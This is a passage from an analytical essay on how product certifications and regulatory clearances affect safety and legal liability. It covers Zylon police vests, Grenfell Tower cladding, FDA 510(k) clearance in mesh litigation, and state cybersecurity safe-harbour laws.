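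Buyers who took "self-extinguishing" literally had good reason to think the foam was safe, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disagreed. By August 1973, the trade magazine *Materials Engineering* was running the headline "FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard" (1973). The FTC's annual report (Federal Trade Commission, 1974) says the agency provisionally accepted an order covering 26 manufacturers. The order restricted deceptive safety claims and required the companies to warn past and future buyers. It also set up a $5 million research committee to develop reliable flammability tests. The committee's task is good evidence that the existing tests were immature.

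In *A Report to the National Commission on Fire Prevention and Control*, written for the plastics industry's trade association, Anyos defended plastics by pointing out that fire death rates fell between 1961 and 1971 while the use of plastics grew. This is a fair reply to the claim that plastics made the whole country more dangerous. But death rates also depend on heating, wiring and smoking, so they could fall even as foam-lined rooms became deadlier. They also can't show whether a foam labelled "self-extinguishing" would go out.

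No single test replaced the old ones. The committee paid for university research, including $37,908 for a project described in Georgia Institute of Technology's *Investigation of the Properties of the Combustion Products Generated by Building Fires* (1978). According to the American Chemistry Council's *Polyurethane Products*, US building codes now have specific rules for how foam insulation must perform in tests and how builders must protect it.

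### Police vests made with Zylon

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Justice Department, publishes a list of bullet-resistant vests that comply with its standard. To test a vest, a laboratory mounts it on clay and shoots it with two types of bullet. The vest has to stop every bullet, and no dent in the clay can be deeper than 44 mm.

Laboratories tested only new vests. Some manufacturers had started using Zylon, a very strong synthetic fibre that weakens when exposed to moisture and light. Many vests had covers that kept out liquid water but let in water vapour, some by design. The vests therefore weakened slowly as police officers wore them.

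Police relied widely on the standard, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005). More than 260 Zylon models from 16 manufacturers complied with it, and officers may have been using over 240,000 Zylon vests in 2003. A police department can't easily test its own vests, because shooting a vest ruins it.

In the summer of 2003, a bullet went through the front of an officer's Zylon vest in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, and seriously injured him. It was the first case reported to NIJ in which a compliant vest appeared to have failed against a bullet it was designed to stop. NIJ then collected worn vests from police departments and shot each one six times:

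| | First phase | Second phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn vests tested | 28 | 75 | 103 |
| At least one bullet went through | 12 | 48 | 60 (58%) |
| Stopped every bullet, but a dent was too deep | 14 | 25 | 39 (38%) |
| Met the standard for new vests | 2 | 2 | 4 (4%) |

A vest counted as penetrated if even one of six bullets got through, so an officer shot once would have had better odds than the table suggests. But the odds were still poor. In the second phase, 14 vests let through one bullet, 24 let through two to five, and 10 let through all six, so between 27 and 43 percent of all shots went through.

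NIJ chose the first group for being in the worst condition. It wanted nearly 500 vests for the second but could get only 75, partly because manufacturers had begun buying vests back. The 58 percent figure is therefore not a good estimate for all Zylon vests in use, but it is enough to show that passing when new did not mean a vest would work after a few years of wear. Officers couldn't spot a bad vest by its age or appearance. Of 53 vests in the second phase that were less than five years old, the usual warranty period, 35 let a bullet through.

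NIJ still hadn't established why the Forest Hills vest failed. Its yarn was up to 30 percent weaker than yarn from new vests, but when NIJ artificially aged vests of the same type and shot them, no bullets got through. One manufacturer, Armor Holdings, said its own extensive testing showed that its vests were safe (Body Armor News, *Armor Holdings, Inc. Reaffirms Confidence in Safety of Its Body Armor Products*). NIJ accepted that its results did not prove every Zylon model had a problem, and no bullets went through the four vests in which Zylon made up less than 15 percent of the layers.

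In August 2005, NIJ announced interim requirements under which a Zylon model would no longer comply unless its manufacturer provided satisfactory evidence that it would keep working throughout its warranty. For models made of other materials, a company officer could instead sign a statement that he reasonably believed the armour would last that long and had objective evidence for it. NIJ relied on manufacturers' declarations because there was no accepted test for worn armour. Its next full standard, in 2008, required laboratories to tumble vests in hot, humid air before shooting them.

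NIJ also urged officers to keep wearing their Zylon vests until they got replacements, since a weakened vest is better than none. The Justice Department made $33.6 million available to help police departments buy new vests, according to American City & County's *Doj Allots $33.6 Million To Replace Zylon Vests*.

### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people in 2017. It spread quickly mainly because of the cladding. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Arconic made the panels and sold them as Reynobond 55 PE.

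For buildings over 18 metres tall, government guidance accepted cladding with either of two fire ratings. The British rating, Class 0, came from tests of how flame spreads across a material's surface and how much the material feeds a fire. The European rating, Class B, came from a test of panels cut and shaped as builders would use them.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes two European fire tests that a French laboratory ran on Arconic's cladding panels in December 2004. In one, the panels were flat and riveted to a frame, and they appeared to qualify for Class B. In the other, the panels were folded into trays called cassettes, the form later used at Grenfell Tower, and hung on rails. The laboratory stopped that test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off more than 400 kW of heat.

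To sell the panels for British housing, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a body that certifies construction products. Arconic sent the BBA the result for riveted panels and withheld the one for cassettes, although its contract required it to disclose all its test data. In January 2008, the BBA issued a certificate that covered both forms without distinguishing between them. The certificate stated that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", but the BBA had Class 0 test results for a fire-retardant version and none for the polyethylene version. It treated the European rating as if it were equivalent to Class 0.

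The inquiry concluded that Arconic had acted dishonestly, but it also criticised the BBA. The BBA could have noticed that the Class B rating applied only to riveted panels, because the French laboratory had stated this in its report. The BBA had also asked an outside expert on fire testing for advice on one point, then decided it didn't need the advice.

In April 2014, Arconic gave the certificate to Grenfell Tower's cladding contractor, which passed it to the main contractor and the architect. The certificate covered only panels in certain colours and finishes, and the colour used on the tower wasn't one of them.

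People inside Arconic had known about the problem for years. In 2006, its UK sales representative told senior colleagues that the company had been giving customers certificates that didn't apply to the products they were buying. A year later, its marketing manager attended a talk in Oslo where the speaker asked who would be responsible if a building with polyethylene-core panels caught fire and killed 60 to 70 people. An Arconic executive told the inquiry that the cassette result would probably have stayed secret if the fire had not happened.

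The BBA dropped the "may be regarded as" wording from a new certificate in August 2017. In 2018, the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new high-rise homes in England, so a good test result was no longer enough to allow their use on those buildings. The inquiry recommended a new construction regulator and an urgent review of the fire guidance, according to CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*.

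### Bad tests and hidden results

The foam and vest tests measured the wrong thing, so the remedy was a better test.

The cassette test at Arconic's French laboratory was a good one because it used the panels in the form that the builders later chose, and it revealed how dangerously they burned. A better test would not have helped, because Arconic would have hidden that result too. It might have helped to require laboratories to send every result directly to the certification body, including results from tests they stopped early.

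The test on riveted panels may have been less reliable than it looked. In an internal email in 2016, an Arconic manager described "arranging" the system to pass. The inquiry couldn't establish what he meant, but it noted that the laboratory had left a gap of at least 50 mm behind the panels, while later tests used a more realistic 20 mm, and it concluded that the result was probably unrepresentative. Repeating the test with panels installed as they would be on a building could have revealed this.

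Arconic's dishonesty was only part of the problem, because a panel with a polyethylene core could earn a Class 0 rating honestly. In 1997, an earlier Arconic panel with a 3 mm polyethylene core got results good enough for Class 0. The inquiry rightly said that nobody could apply those results to Reynobond 55 PE, which had a different core and coating. But if Arconic had put Reynobond 55 PE through the same tests and disclosed everything, it might still have ended up with a Class 0 rating for panels that were unsafe on a tower.

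### How a certificate changes a regulator's work

A certificate can replace a regulator's own inspection, put the burden of proof on anyone who doubts the product, and delay attention to reports of problems. The three cases support these claims to different degrees.

The best evidence that certificates replace inspection comes from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors in England and Wales and also issued its own certificates. In a passage of the inquiry report reposted on the forum Hereford Voice, a Mr Jones says he agreed to assess a product for LABC partly because he knew there would be a second check. The second reviewer told the inquiry that he would probably not have looked beyond the BBA certificate. Mr Jones understood that LABC relied completely on BBA certificates. The product was an insulation board, not Reynobond, but reviewers with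 the same habit would have missed the errors in the Reynobond certificate. The second check added nothing, much as a chain of FDA clearances adds no safety evidence that the first device lacked. The vests are weaker evidence, because few police departments would have fired test shots at their own vests even without NIJ's list.

Before 2005, a vest that had passed when new stayed on NIJ's list unless somebody found a reason to remove it. NIJ's 2005 interim requirements shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers of Zylon vests, who had to show that their vests would last.

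The FTC found it much harder to change the rules for certificates in general. In December 1978, it proposed a rule on product standards and certification across all industries. It collected 1,200 written comments, heard 200 witnesses and compiled a record of about 90,000 pages, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Procedures for Standards and Certification Rulemaking* (1981). In 1980, before the FTC reached a decision, Congress took away its power to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices in this area, though not its power over unfair competition. A rule for every industry should require more evidence than an order about foam, but few people who doubt a certificate could do as much work as the FTC did.

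The claim about delay is the hardest to assess. In a statement reproduced by Common Dreams (2024), the inquiry says warning signs about polyethylene-core panels were emerging as early as 1991, and that the government failed to amend its guidance properly. The BBA didn't certify Reynobond 55 PE until 2008, so its certificate can't explain the first 17 years of the 26-year delay. The guidance, which accepted Class 0 as good enough, is a more likely cause.

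Regulators also corrected their standards when they had field data. NIJ began its review promptly after the Forest Hills shooting and changed its requirements about two years later, without waiting for proof that every Zylon model was faulty. It had an advantage over fire regulators because it could collect worn vests and shoot them in a laboratory. A fire destroys much of the evidence, and at Grenfell the most useful data were in Arconic's files.

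NIJ could have acted even sooner. Toyobo, which made Zylon, had reported by 2001 that heat, humidity and light weakened the fibre. Routine tests of just a few worn vests could have revealed the problem. At the 58 percent failure rate NIJ later found, shooting five vests would have had about a 99 percent chance of producing at least one failure. If newer vests had failed half as often, shooting ten would have had a 97 percent chance.

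## How much weight do courts give to a clearance or a security certificate?

When someone sues over an injury, the product's maker will often cite a clearance or certificate as evidence that it took reasonable care. US courts usually let the jury consider this evidence but don't treat it as a complete defence. However, some federal approvals block the lawsuit altogether, and some states have created defences by statute. In many surgical mesh lawsuits, by contrast, judges did not let the jury hear about the clearance.

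### Compliance as evidence of care

The Restatements summarize US common law, and judges often follow them, though they don't have to. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person is negligent if, without an excuse, they violate a statute designed to prevent the kind of accident they caused and to protect people like the victim. Compliance with a statute carries much less weight. Wittlin explains in *Evidence of Compliance* that the Third Restatement treats compliance with a safety statute or regulation as evidence, but not proof, that a product's design was not defective.

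Violating a safety standard counts against a maker more than compliance counts in its favor, because courts regard these standards as minimums. Suppose a regulation requires hospital door locks to open automatically in a fire. A maker whose lock stays shut has broken the rule and is probably negligent. If the lock opens, the maker has complied, but a jury could still find that it was careless to let strangers request digital keys from its website, a risk the regulation doesn't cover.

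Pennsylvania gives compliance even less weight. In *Sullivan v. Werner*, Justice Mundy (2023) concluded that evidence of compliance with industry and government standards remains inadmissible in products liability cases. Her opinion announced the court's judgment, which means that a majority agreed on the result but not on all the reasoning. Wittlin describes the state as in a decided minority. Its rule makes the most sense under strict liability, where the jury judges the product and not the maker's conduct, because a careful company can still make a dangerous product.

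Geistfeld (2023) argues that one principle explains how courts treat violations, compliance and conflicts with federal law. Under this principle, the treatment depends on whether the statute or regulation rests on a policy decision relevant to the injured person's claim. A clearance should therefore count for little if the regulator never decided whether the device was safe enough.

### When federal approval blocks a claim

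Most US injury claims rest on state law. Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a rule called pre-emption. The 1976 law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A manufacturer that shows a claim is pre-empted defeats it without a jury considering whether the device was dangerous.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had given the lead 510(k) clearance in 1982, finding it equivalent to leads already on sale. The maker, Medtronic, argued that the clearance amounted to a federal design requirement, so a Florida jury could not find the design negligent.

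The US Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Stevens (1996), in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr*, quoted the lower court's conclusion that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". He used figures from a 1987 hearing to show that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on premarket approval, its more rigorous process. The FDA's letter had warned Medtronic that clearance did not denote official approval. In the court's view, clearance only let Medtronic compete on the same terms as companies already selling such devices in 1976, and those companies could face negligence claims.

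The court reached the opposite result for a fully approved device. In 1996, a balloon catheter ruptured in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, although the label gave a limit of 8 and warned against using it in arteries like Riegel's. The Riegels claimed that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture broke New York law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) held that federal law blocked these claims. Justice Scalia wrote that premarket approval "is federal safety review", and a maker must then build the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. A jury that found the design unreasonable would in effect require a different device.

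The two rulings are consistent because the maker gets more protection when the FDA has examined safety more closely. Few devices get that protection, since nearly all go through 510(k). But if the FDA's review missed a flaw in an approved device, an injured patient may have no claim over the design. The patient can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements, because *Lohr* allows state claims that duplicate those requirements.

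A private security certificate can't block a lawsuit in this way, because it isn't federal law. At most, it is evidence of care, as 510(k) clearance was for the makers of surgical mesh.

### Why judges kept clearance from mesh juries

Surgeons implanted pelvic mesh to treat incontinence and prolapse, in which organs slip out of place. Patients who suffered pain and other complications filed more than 100,000 cases. Under *Lohr*, manufacturers could not use 510(k) clearance to block these claims, so they tried to show the clearance to juries as evidence that they had behaved reasonably.

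Donna Cisson's case was the first to reach a verdict in a group of more than 70,000 federal cases. She received an Avaulta Plus implant, made by C. R. Bard, in May 2009. Three months later, her doctor found a band of scar tissue as taut as a "banjo string". The trial judge excluded all evidence of the implant's clearance, and in 2013 the jury awarded her $250,000 in compensation and $1.75 million in punitive damages.

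On Bard's appeal, the Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of evidence about 510(k) clearance in *Cisson v. C. R. Bard, Inc* (2016). It applied Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will mislead the jury, confuse the issues, cause unfair prejudice or waste time. The court reasoned that the value of the evidence depended on how far the 510(k) process protects consumers, and concluded that clearance provides little specific information about a product's safety.

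The court also thought the evidence could do harm. Bard planned to describe the FDA's review as "thorough" and "robust". Cisson planned to reply that this description was wildly exaggerated and that Bard had not told the FDA everything it should have. The trial judge expected a "mini-trial" about the FDA, with hours or even days of testimony, and worried that jurors might then wrongly conclude that compliance proved the mesh was safe.

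Clearance was especially weak evidence in these cases because other mesh makers had it too. The FDA has cleared more than a hundred applications for mesh to treat prolapse. Clearance may keep some bad devices off the market, but a jury can't use it to tell a dangerous cleared mesh from a safe one.

The Fourth Circuit was less convincing on punitive damages, which under Georgia law require something like wilful misconduct. It suggested that choosing 510(k) could count against Bard as a way to minimise the burden of compliance, even though 510(k) was the FDA's ordinary route for mesh at the time. In a later case about hernia mesh, a federal judge in Ohio barred the plaintiff from arguing that Bard should have sought premarket approval, because that route was for a higher-risk class of device.

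A year after *Cisson*, Judge Motz (2017), in *Jo Huskey v. Ethicon, Inc*, upheld a similar exclusion. Jo Huskey had received a mesh sling for incontinence, and the jury awarded her and her husband about $3.3 million. Ethicon, the maker, argued that the FDA's review of its sling did focus on safety. Motz replied that this would make things worse, because the trial would then turn to how rigorous the review was and how forthcoming Ethicon had been. This reasoning works against a company whose device did get a careful review, because better evidence about the review would take up more of the jury's time.

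The trial judge in *Huskey* also excluded the conclusions of a 2011 FDA advisory committee, which had reviewed published studies and found evidence that first-generation slings were safe and effective. Excluding these conclusions is harder to justify than excluding the clearance, because the committee did consider safety. However, the judge let Ethicon show the jury the studies themselves, and the committee had done no research of its own on the sling, so the jury missed only the committee's expert summary.

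Another federal appeals court ruled the same way in *Eghnayem v. Boston Scientific* (2017). Boston Scientific complained that the plaintiffs had accused it of doing too little safety testing while it couldn't mention the clearance. The court held that evidence of the clearance had little value and might have led jurors to think the case was about following federal rules. It rejected the argument that a jury instruction would have changed that balance enough to make excluding the evidence wrong.

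The agreement among these courts is weaker evidence than it appears. The same judge, Joseph Goodwin, excluded the clearance in both *Cisson* and *Huskey*. Appeals courts also asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, so they could uphold an exclusion without deciding whether they would have made the same ruling.

### The case for letting jurors hear about it

Bard argued in *Cisson* that *Lohr* was the wrong precedent because the Supreme Court had decided only that clearance doesn't block a lawsuit, not whether a jury may hear about it. Evidence can be useful without settling a case. The Fourth Circuit answered that the Supreme Court had reached its result by finding that clearance isn't a safety requirement, and that this finding also bears on how much clearance shows about safety. Both points are sound. *Lohr* gives a good reason to think clearance is weak evidence of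 safety, but that doesn't mean a jury should never hear about the clearance.

Yeary (2016), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, found it hard to believe that anyone could call the regulator's process for bringing a product to market irrelevant. The Fourth Circuit had avoided deciding whether the process was relevant by relying on Rule 403. Her objection is strongest when the dispute is about the maker's conduct. Clearance reveals little about whether a mesh will injure a patient, but it may explain why the company sold the mesh without a clinical trial.

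The New Jersey Supreme Court used this distinction to decide *Hrymoc v. Ethicon* (2023), which included a claim against Bard by Mary McGinnis and her husband. Their lawyer repeatedly told the jury that Bard had not run clinical trials on two of its mesh devices, and the trial judge told jurors to consider how far Bard had tested the devices. But because the judge had excluded all mention of clearance, Bard couldn't explain that the FDA had let it sell both devices without trials.

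The court ordered a new trial. It held that 510(k) evidence is generally inadmissible because it could mislead jurors about safety, but that the plaintiffs had "opened the door" by attacking the lack of clinical trials. If they did so again, Bard could use the clearance only to answer that criticism, not as evidence that the mesh was safe. The judge would have to tell the jury that 510(k) is only a comparison with an earlier device. Bexis, writing on the blog where Yeary had criticised *Cisson*, welcomed the new trial but called the general rule against the evidence "not so hot".

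Judge Accurso agreed with the result in *Hrymoc* but would ordinarily admit evidence of 510(k) clearance for devices like these. She pointed out that Lohr's pacemaker lead was cleared as equivalent to a device that the FDA had never reviewed for safety. The FDA had, however, classified surgical mesh in 1988 on the advice of three expert panels, which found an "established history of safe and effective use". In her view, federal courts had discredited all 510(k) reviews because of a weakness that applied only to some.

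Her distinction matters, but it helps the case for pelvic mesh less than it seems to. The 1988 classification was for general surgical mesh, used for purposes such as hernia repair. The FDA began accepting applications for prolapse mesh under that classification in 1992. In 2016, it moved prolapse mesh into the highest-risk class, which requires premarket approval. A long record in hernia repair is good evidence about that use, but prolapse repair treats a different condition in a different part of the body.

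### Do limiting instructions work?

Courts can compromise by admitting the clearance and telling jurors what it means. A federal judge in Arizona did this in *Booker* (2018), a case about Bard's blood-clot filters, calling clearance a "piece of the evidentiary puzzle". Bard could not describe it as FDA approval, and the plaintiff could explain that the process was only a comparison. The judge thought that leaving out the FDA might also mislead jurors, since many of the events in the case happened during its review.

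An Ohio trial shows how hard it can be to limit what a jury hears about a clearance. In *Johns v. Bard*, the judge admitted a hernia mesh's FDA clearance but told the jury that the agency had not vouched for the mesh's safety. He also barred experts from explaining the legal meaning of the clearance process. One witness still testified that clearance covers uses for which there is scientific evidence of reasonable safety and effectiveness. After an objection, the judge had to remind the jury that clearance was not a decision that the product was safe and effective. At other points, he struck testimony about the FDA's intentions and federal regulations.

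Later that year, the same judge took a stricter approach in a case brought by Antonio Milanesi, whose surgeon had used a large hernia patch (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, *Motions in Limine Order No. 15*, 2021). The FDA had cleared only the small and medium sizes, and Bard had decided that the large one didn't need its own application. The judge excluded evidence about the 510(k) process because the large patch had never been through it. But he let both sides discuss Bard's decision not to apply, and he planned to explain the FDA's rules to the jury.

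The interruptions in *Johns* show that an instruction takes work to enforce, but not that the jurors misunderstood it. Surveys in which physicians admit they poorly understand device approval give judges some reason to worry that jurors will misunderstand it too. But jurors, unlike busy physicians, hear from both sides and get an explanation from a judge. A mock-jury experiment could measure the effects of mentioning clearance and of giving an instruction by presenting people with the same case with neither, with clearance alone, or with both.

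Until there is better evidence, the New Jersey approach seems the most sensible. It excludes clearance as evidence that the mesh was safe, which clearance can't establish, but lets the maker use it when the plaintiff attacks the lack of trials. The same approach would suit a security certificate. A lock maker accused of never having its product tested should be able to show the jury its laboratory report, but not to suggest that its website was secure.

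### Suing the assessor

A company that relied on a bad certificate might prefer to sue the assessor, especially if the certified firm has no money left. The best-known attempt in payment-card security involved CardSystems Solutions, which processed card payments for merchants. In 2004, CardSystems won certification under Visa's security rules, a forerunner of PCI DSS, after an assessment by the technology company Savvis. In 2005, news broke that an intruder had got into its network and exposed about 40 million card accounts. Its chief executive admitted that it had kept card records it was not supposed to store.

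Merrick Bank, which used CardSystems to process payments for its merchants, sued Savvis in 2008, alleging that it had been negligent in finding CardSystems compliant. The bank said the breach had cost it about $16 million. It isn't clear how the case ended, so it shows what a bank can argue more than what a court will accept.

Merrick's first difficulty was showing that the assessor owed it a duty of care, because the assessor's client was CardSystems. US courts are reluctant to make a professional pay for a stranger's purely financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, a lender sued accountants who had certified the balance sheet of a company that turned out to be insolvent. Judge Cardozo ruled that the accountants were not liable to the lender for ordinary negligence, because otherwise one slip could expose them to claims from everyone who read the balance sheet. The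 lender could still sue for fraud. Many states now also allow negligence claims by a limited group of readers who the accountant knew would rely on the work.

Merrick had a better argument than most third parties would. The card networks expected banks to use compliant processors, so an assessor could foresee that a bank would act on its report. A shopper whose card number was stolen would have a much weaker claim, since the assessor was not writing for shoppers.

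A plaintiff usually also has to show that it reasonably relied on the certificate. A bank that would have hired CardSystems without the certificate didn't lose money because of it. The plaintiff also has to connect the assessor's mistake to the loss. The connection is direct if Savvis overlooked forbidden records that the intruder later took. But if the intruder used a weakness that appeared after the assessment, Savvis could say that its report was correct at the time.

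Reliance was a bigger problem for the banks that sued Target and its assessor, Trustwave, in 2014. Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank had issued cards to customers who shopped at Target. They hadn't chosen Target as a business partner, so they would have had difficulty showing that its certificate changed what they did. They alleged instead that Target had outsourced its data security to Trustwave, which denied this and said it did not monitor Target's network. The banks soon withdrew the suit, so no court ruled on whether Trustwave owed them anything.

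Disclaimers are another obstacle. An assessor's contract often caps what its client can recover. The cap may not bind a bank that never signed the contract, but a clear warning, like the one Mastercard puts on its list of compliant companies, can make the bank's reliance look unreasonable. If the hospital sued the laboratory that tested its locks, the laboratory would point out that its report covered only the radio link. That defence would be fair if the report stated this limit where a hospital manager would see it, but much less fair if the laboratory had advertised its mark as proof of a secure lock and mentioned the limit only in an appendix.

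## What happens when a statute rewards compliance with a security framework?

Courts usually treat compliance with a standard as one piece of evidence that a company took reasonable care. Legislatures can give compliance more weight through safe-harbour statutes, which offer a defence, a presumption or lower damages to defendants that followed a listed framework (a published set of security practices). Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the model for most US laws of this kind.

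*Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces the act to a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide. Regulators investigated for five years, and the settlement talks kept returning to the question of what counts as reasonable security, which nobody could answer. Ohio's attorney general set up a group of experts, who concluded that scaring businesses into better security had not worked and proposed an economic reward instead. California took the opposite approach in 2018, with a new privacy law that let people sue companies that failed to maintain reasonable security (ZwillGen, *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses*, 2018).

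### What Ohio's act requires

The act is in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. To use the defence, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. It has three options:

- Any company can use a general framework. The list includes the cybersecurity framework from NIST (the US standards institute), the CIS Controls and the ISO 27000 family, which includes ISO 27001.
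- A regulated company can use the security rules that already apply to it, such as the federal rules for health data.
- A company that handles card payments can use PCI DSS, but only together with one of the general frameworks.

The definition of "reasonably conforms" is circular, because a programme reasonably conforms to a framework if it reasonably conforms to the current version. The act is more specific about how big the programme should be, which depends on the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. A five-person company therefore doesn't need as large a programme as a bank, but a judge or jury may have to decide how small a programme is enough. When the publisher revises a framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

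A company doesn't need a certificate to qualify. An ISO 27001 certificate could help prove conformity if its scope included the system that thieves broke into. NIST doesn't certify companies against its framework, so a company that chose that framework would have to rely on its own records and probably an expert witness.

The act doesn't specify who has to prove conformity, but it calls the protection an "affirmative defense", which a defendant normally has to prove. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) reads it that way too.

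The defence covers only tort claims, such as negligence, which allege that poor security controls led to a data breach. It doesn't cover breach of contract, and the experts failed to get the bill to include protection from enforcement by the attorney general. Curtiss overstates the reward by describing it as effective immunity from civil lawsuits.

The breach must also involve personal data and create a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. If the hospital sued over its stolen drugs, the maker of its door locks probably couldn't use the defence, because the thief took a digital key, not personal data. If the thief had also copied employees' Social Security numbers from the website, and the employees had sued for negligence, the defence might have applied.

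### What other states offer

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists nine states that limit liability after a breach. Oklahoma's law was the most recent as of April 2026:

| State | In force | What the company must do | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2018 | Follow a programme based on a listed framework | Defence to tort claims |
| Utah | 2021 | Much the same, but "reasonably comply" with the programme | Defence to any state-law claim about poor controls, response or notification |
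| Iowa | 2023 | Much the same as Ohio, with a different test of how big the programme must be | Defence to tort claims |
| Oklahoma | 2026 | Use "reasonable safeguards" and notify people of breaches | Defence to claims under the state's breach law, and no civil penalties |
| Connecticut | 2021 | Follow a programme based on a listed framework | No punitive damages in tort claims |
| Texas | 2025 | Have fewer than 250 employees and a programme suited to its size | No punitive damages |
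| Nevada | 2010 | Comply with PCI DSS if it takes cards, or encrypt data if it doesn't | No damages for the breach |
| Tennessee | 2024 | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
| Nebraska | 2025 | Avoid gross or wilful negligence | No liability in class actions |

Utah's defence is the broadest, but a company loses it if the company knew about a threat, didn't act in a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Curtiss objects that Utah requires only reasonable compliance with the written programme, and questions the point of a programme that nobody has to follow fully.

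Connecticut's reward may be worth very little. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it doesn't apply if the failure was due to gross negligence or wilful or wanton conduct. But courts generally award punitive damages only for conduct about that bad, so the law would probably change the result in few cases. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls the Texas law the weakest because it covers only small businesses. For a business that qualifies, though, it could be worth more than Connecticut's, since Crowell & Moring list no exception for gross negligence.

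The class-action laws could be worth far more to a company, even though they still allow individual claims. Suppose a breach costs each of 110,000 people $200. Together they could claim $22 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $200. The National Law Review notes that this protection doesn't depend on the company's security programme. Tennessee and Nebraska therefore give companies little reason to do more than avoid gross negligence.

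The card networks claim that no company was compliant with PCI DSS when it was breached. If Nevada's courts accepted that claim, no merchant that took cards could ever use the protection that Nevada's law offers for compliance.

### The defences in court

No court seems to have ruled on whether a company qualified for Ohio's or Utah's defence. This isn't very surprising, because the defence depends on facts about the company's security that a judge can't usually decide at the start of a case, and many defendants settle before trial.

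A federal court considered Tennessee's class-action law in *Haney v. Charter Foods North, LLC* (FindLaw). In January 2023, a criminal group called LockBit broke into the systems of a company that runs fast-food restaurants and stole data that included the names and Social Security numbers of an estimated 110,000 current and former employees. Some of them sued, and the law took effect a year later, while the case was under way. The company argued that the law protected it anyway.

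The judge ruled that the new law didn't apply to the case. Tennessee courts apply a new law to pending cases only if it changes procedure or remedies, and this one changed what a plaintiff has to prove from ordinary negligence to something worse. The judge therefore didn't need to decide whether the company had been grossly negligent. The ruling also gives no guidance on how a court would judge conformity with a framework, since Tennessee's law doesn't require it.

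In *Haney*, the judge let the employees pursue two main claims, negligence and breach of an implied contract to protect the data they had to hand over to get their jobs. A defence like Ohio's would cover only the negligence claim.

### Florida's veto and the incentive problem

In 2024, Florida's legislature passed a bill to limit the liability of local governments and companies that substantially complied with listed cybersecurity standards. Under The Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 473* (2024), certain failures would not have counted as evidence of negligence, although the defendant would have had the burden of proof on some points. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill in June, warning in a letter quoted by McKnight's Senior Living that it "could result in Floridians' data being less secure". The Capitolist's *Florida cybersecurity liability bill vetoed over data protection concerns* reports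 that he was also concerned that consumers would have less recourse after a breach. West Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill that year, according to Troutman Pepper's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbors* (2024).

It may seem strange that rewarding security could make data less secure. Here is an invented company with a 10 percent chance of a breach each year. A breach would cost it $1 million in repairs and lost business and $4 million in lawsuits. It can spend $200,000 a year on controls that a framework lists, or the same amount on an unlisted control that suits its systems better. Assume that the listed controls are enough to qualify for the defence, and that the defence stops all the lawsuits:

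| What the company buys | Chance of a breach | Yearly cost without the defence | Yearly cost with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Listed controls | 7% | $550,000 | $270,000 |
| Unlisted control | 4% | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The yearly cost is the price of the controls plus the expected cost of breaches. The defence leads the company to buy the listed controls instead of the unlisted one. This saves the company $130,000 a year, but the chance of a breach rises from 4 percent to 7 percent, and victims can no longer recover their losses by suing.

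The company could buy both the listed controls and the unlisted one. Suppose the unlisted control cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, from 7 percent to 2.8 percent. Without the defence, adding it would save the company $210,000 a year, slightly more than it costs. With the defence, adding it would save only $42,000, because the company would no longer pay for most of the harm.

The same table provides the best argument for the defence. Suppose another company has never heard of the unlisted control. Without the defence, it will buy nothing, since its expected cost is $500,000 with no controls and $550,000 with the listed ones. With the defence, it will buy the listed controls, and the chance of a breach will fall from 10 percent to 7 percent. Whether a safe harbour improves security therefore depends on what companies would have done without it. It should help most where many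 companies neglect basic controls, and do the most harm where companies know their own weaknesses well.

The company will go back to the unlisted control if it thinks a court will accept the defence less than about 54 percent of the time. If lawsuits would cost only $1 million per breach, it will buy nothing either way.

Iowa tries to prevent underspending by tying the defence to the size of the risk. Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses* explains that a company must spend at least its "maximum probable loss", the possible damage multiplied by the chance that it happens. For the company in the table, that would be $350,000 to $500,000 a year, depending on whether it counted the effect of the listed controls. Either way, the unlisted control would again be cheaper. The rule measures how much a company spends, not what the money achieves. It also relies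 on the company's own calculation, so a company that underestimates its risk can qualify by spending less.

### The case for safe harbours

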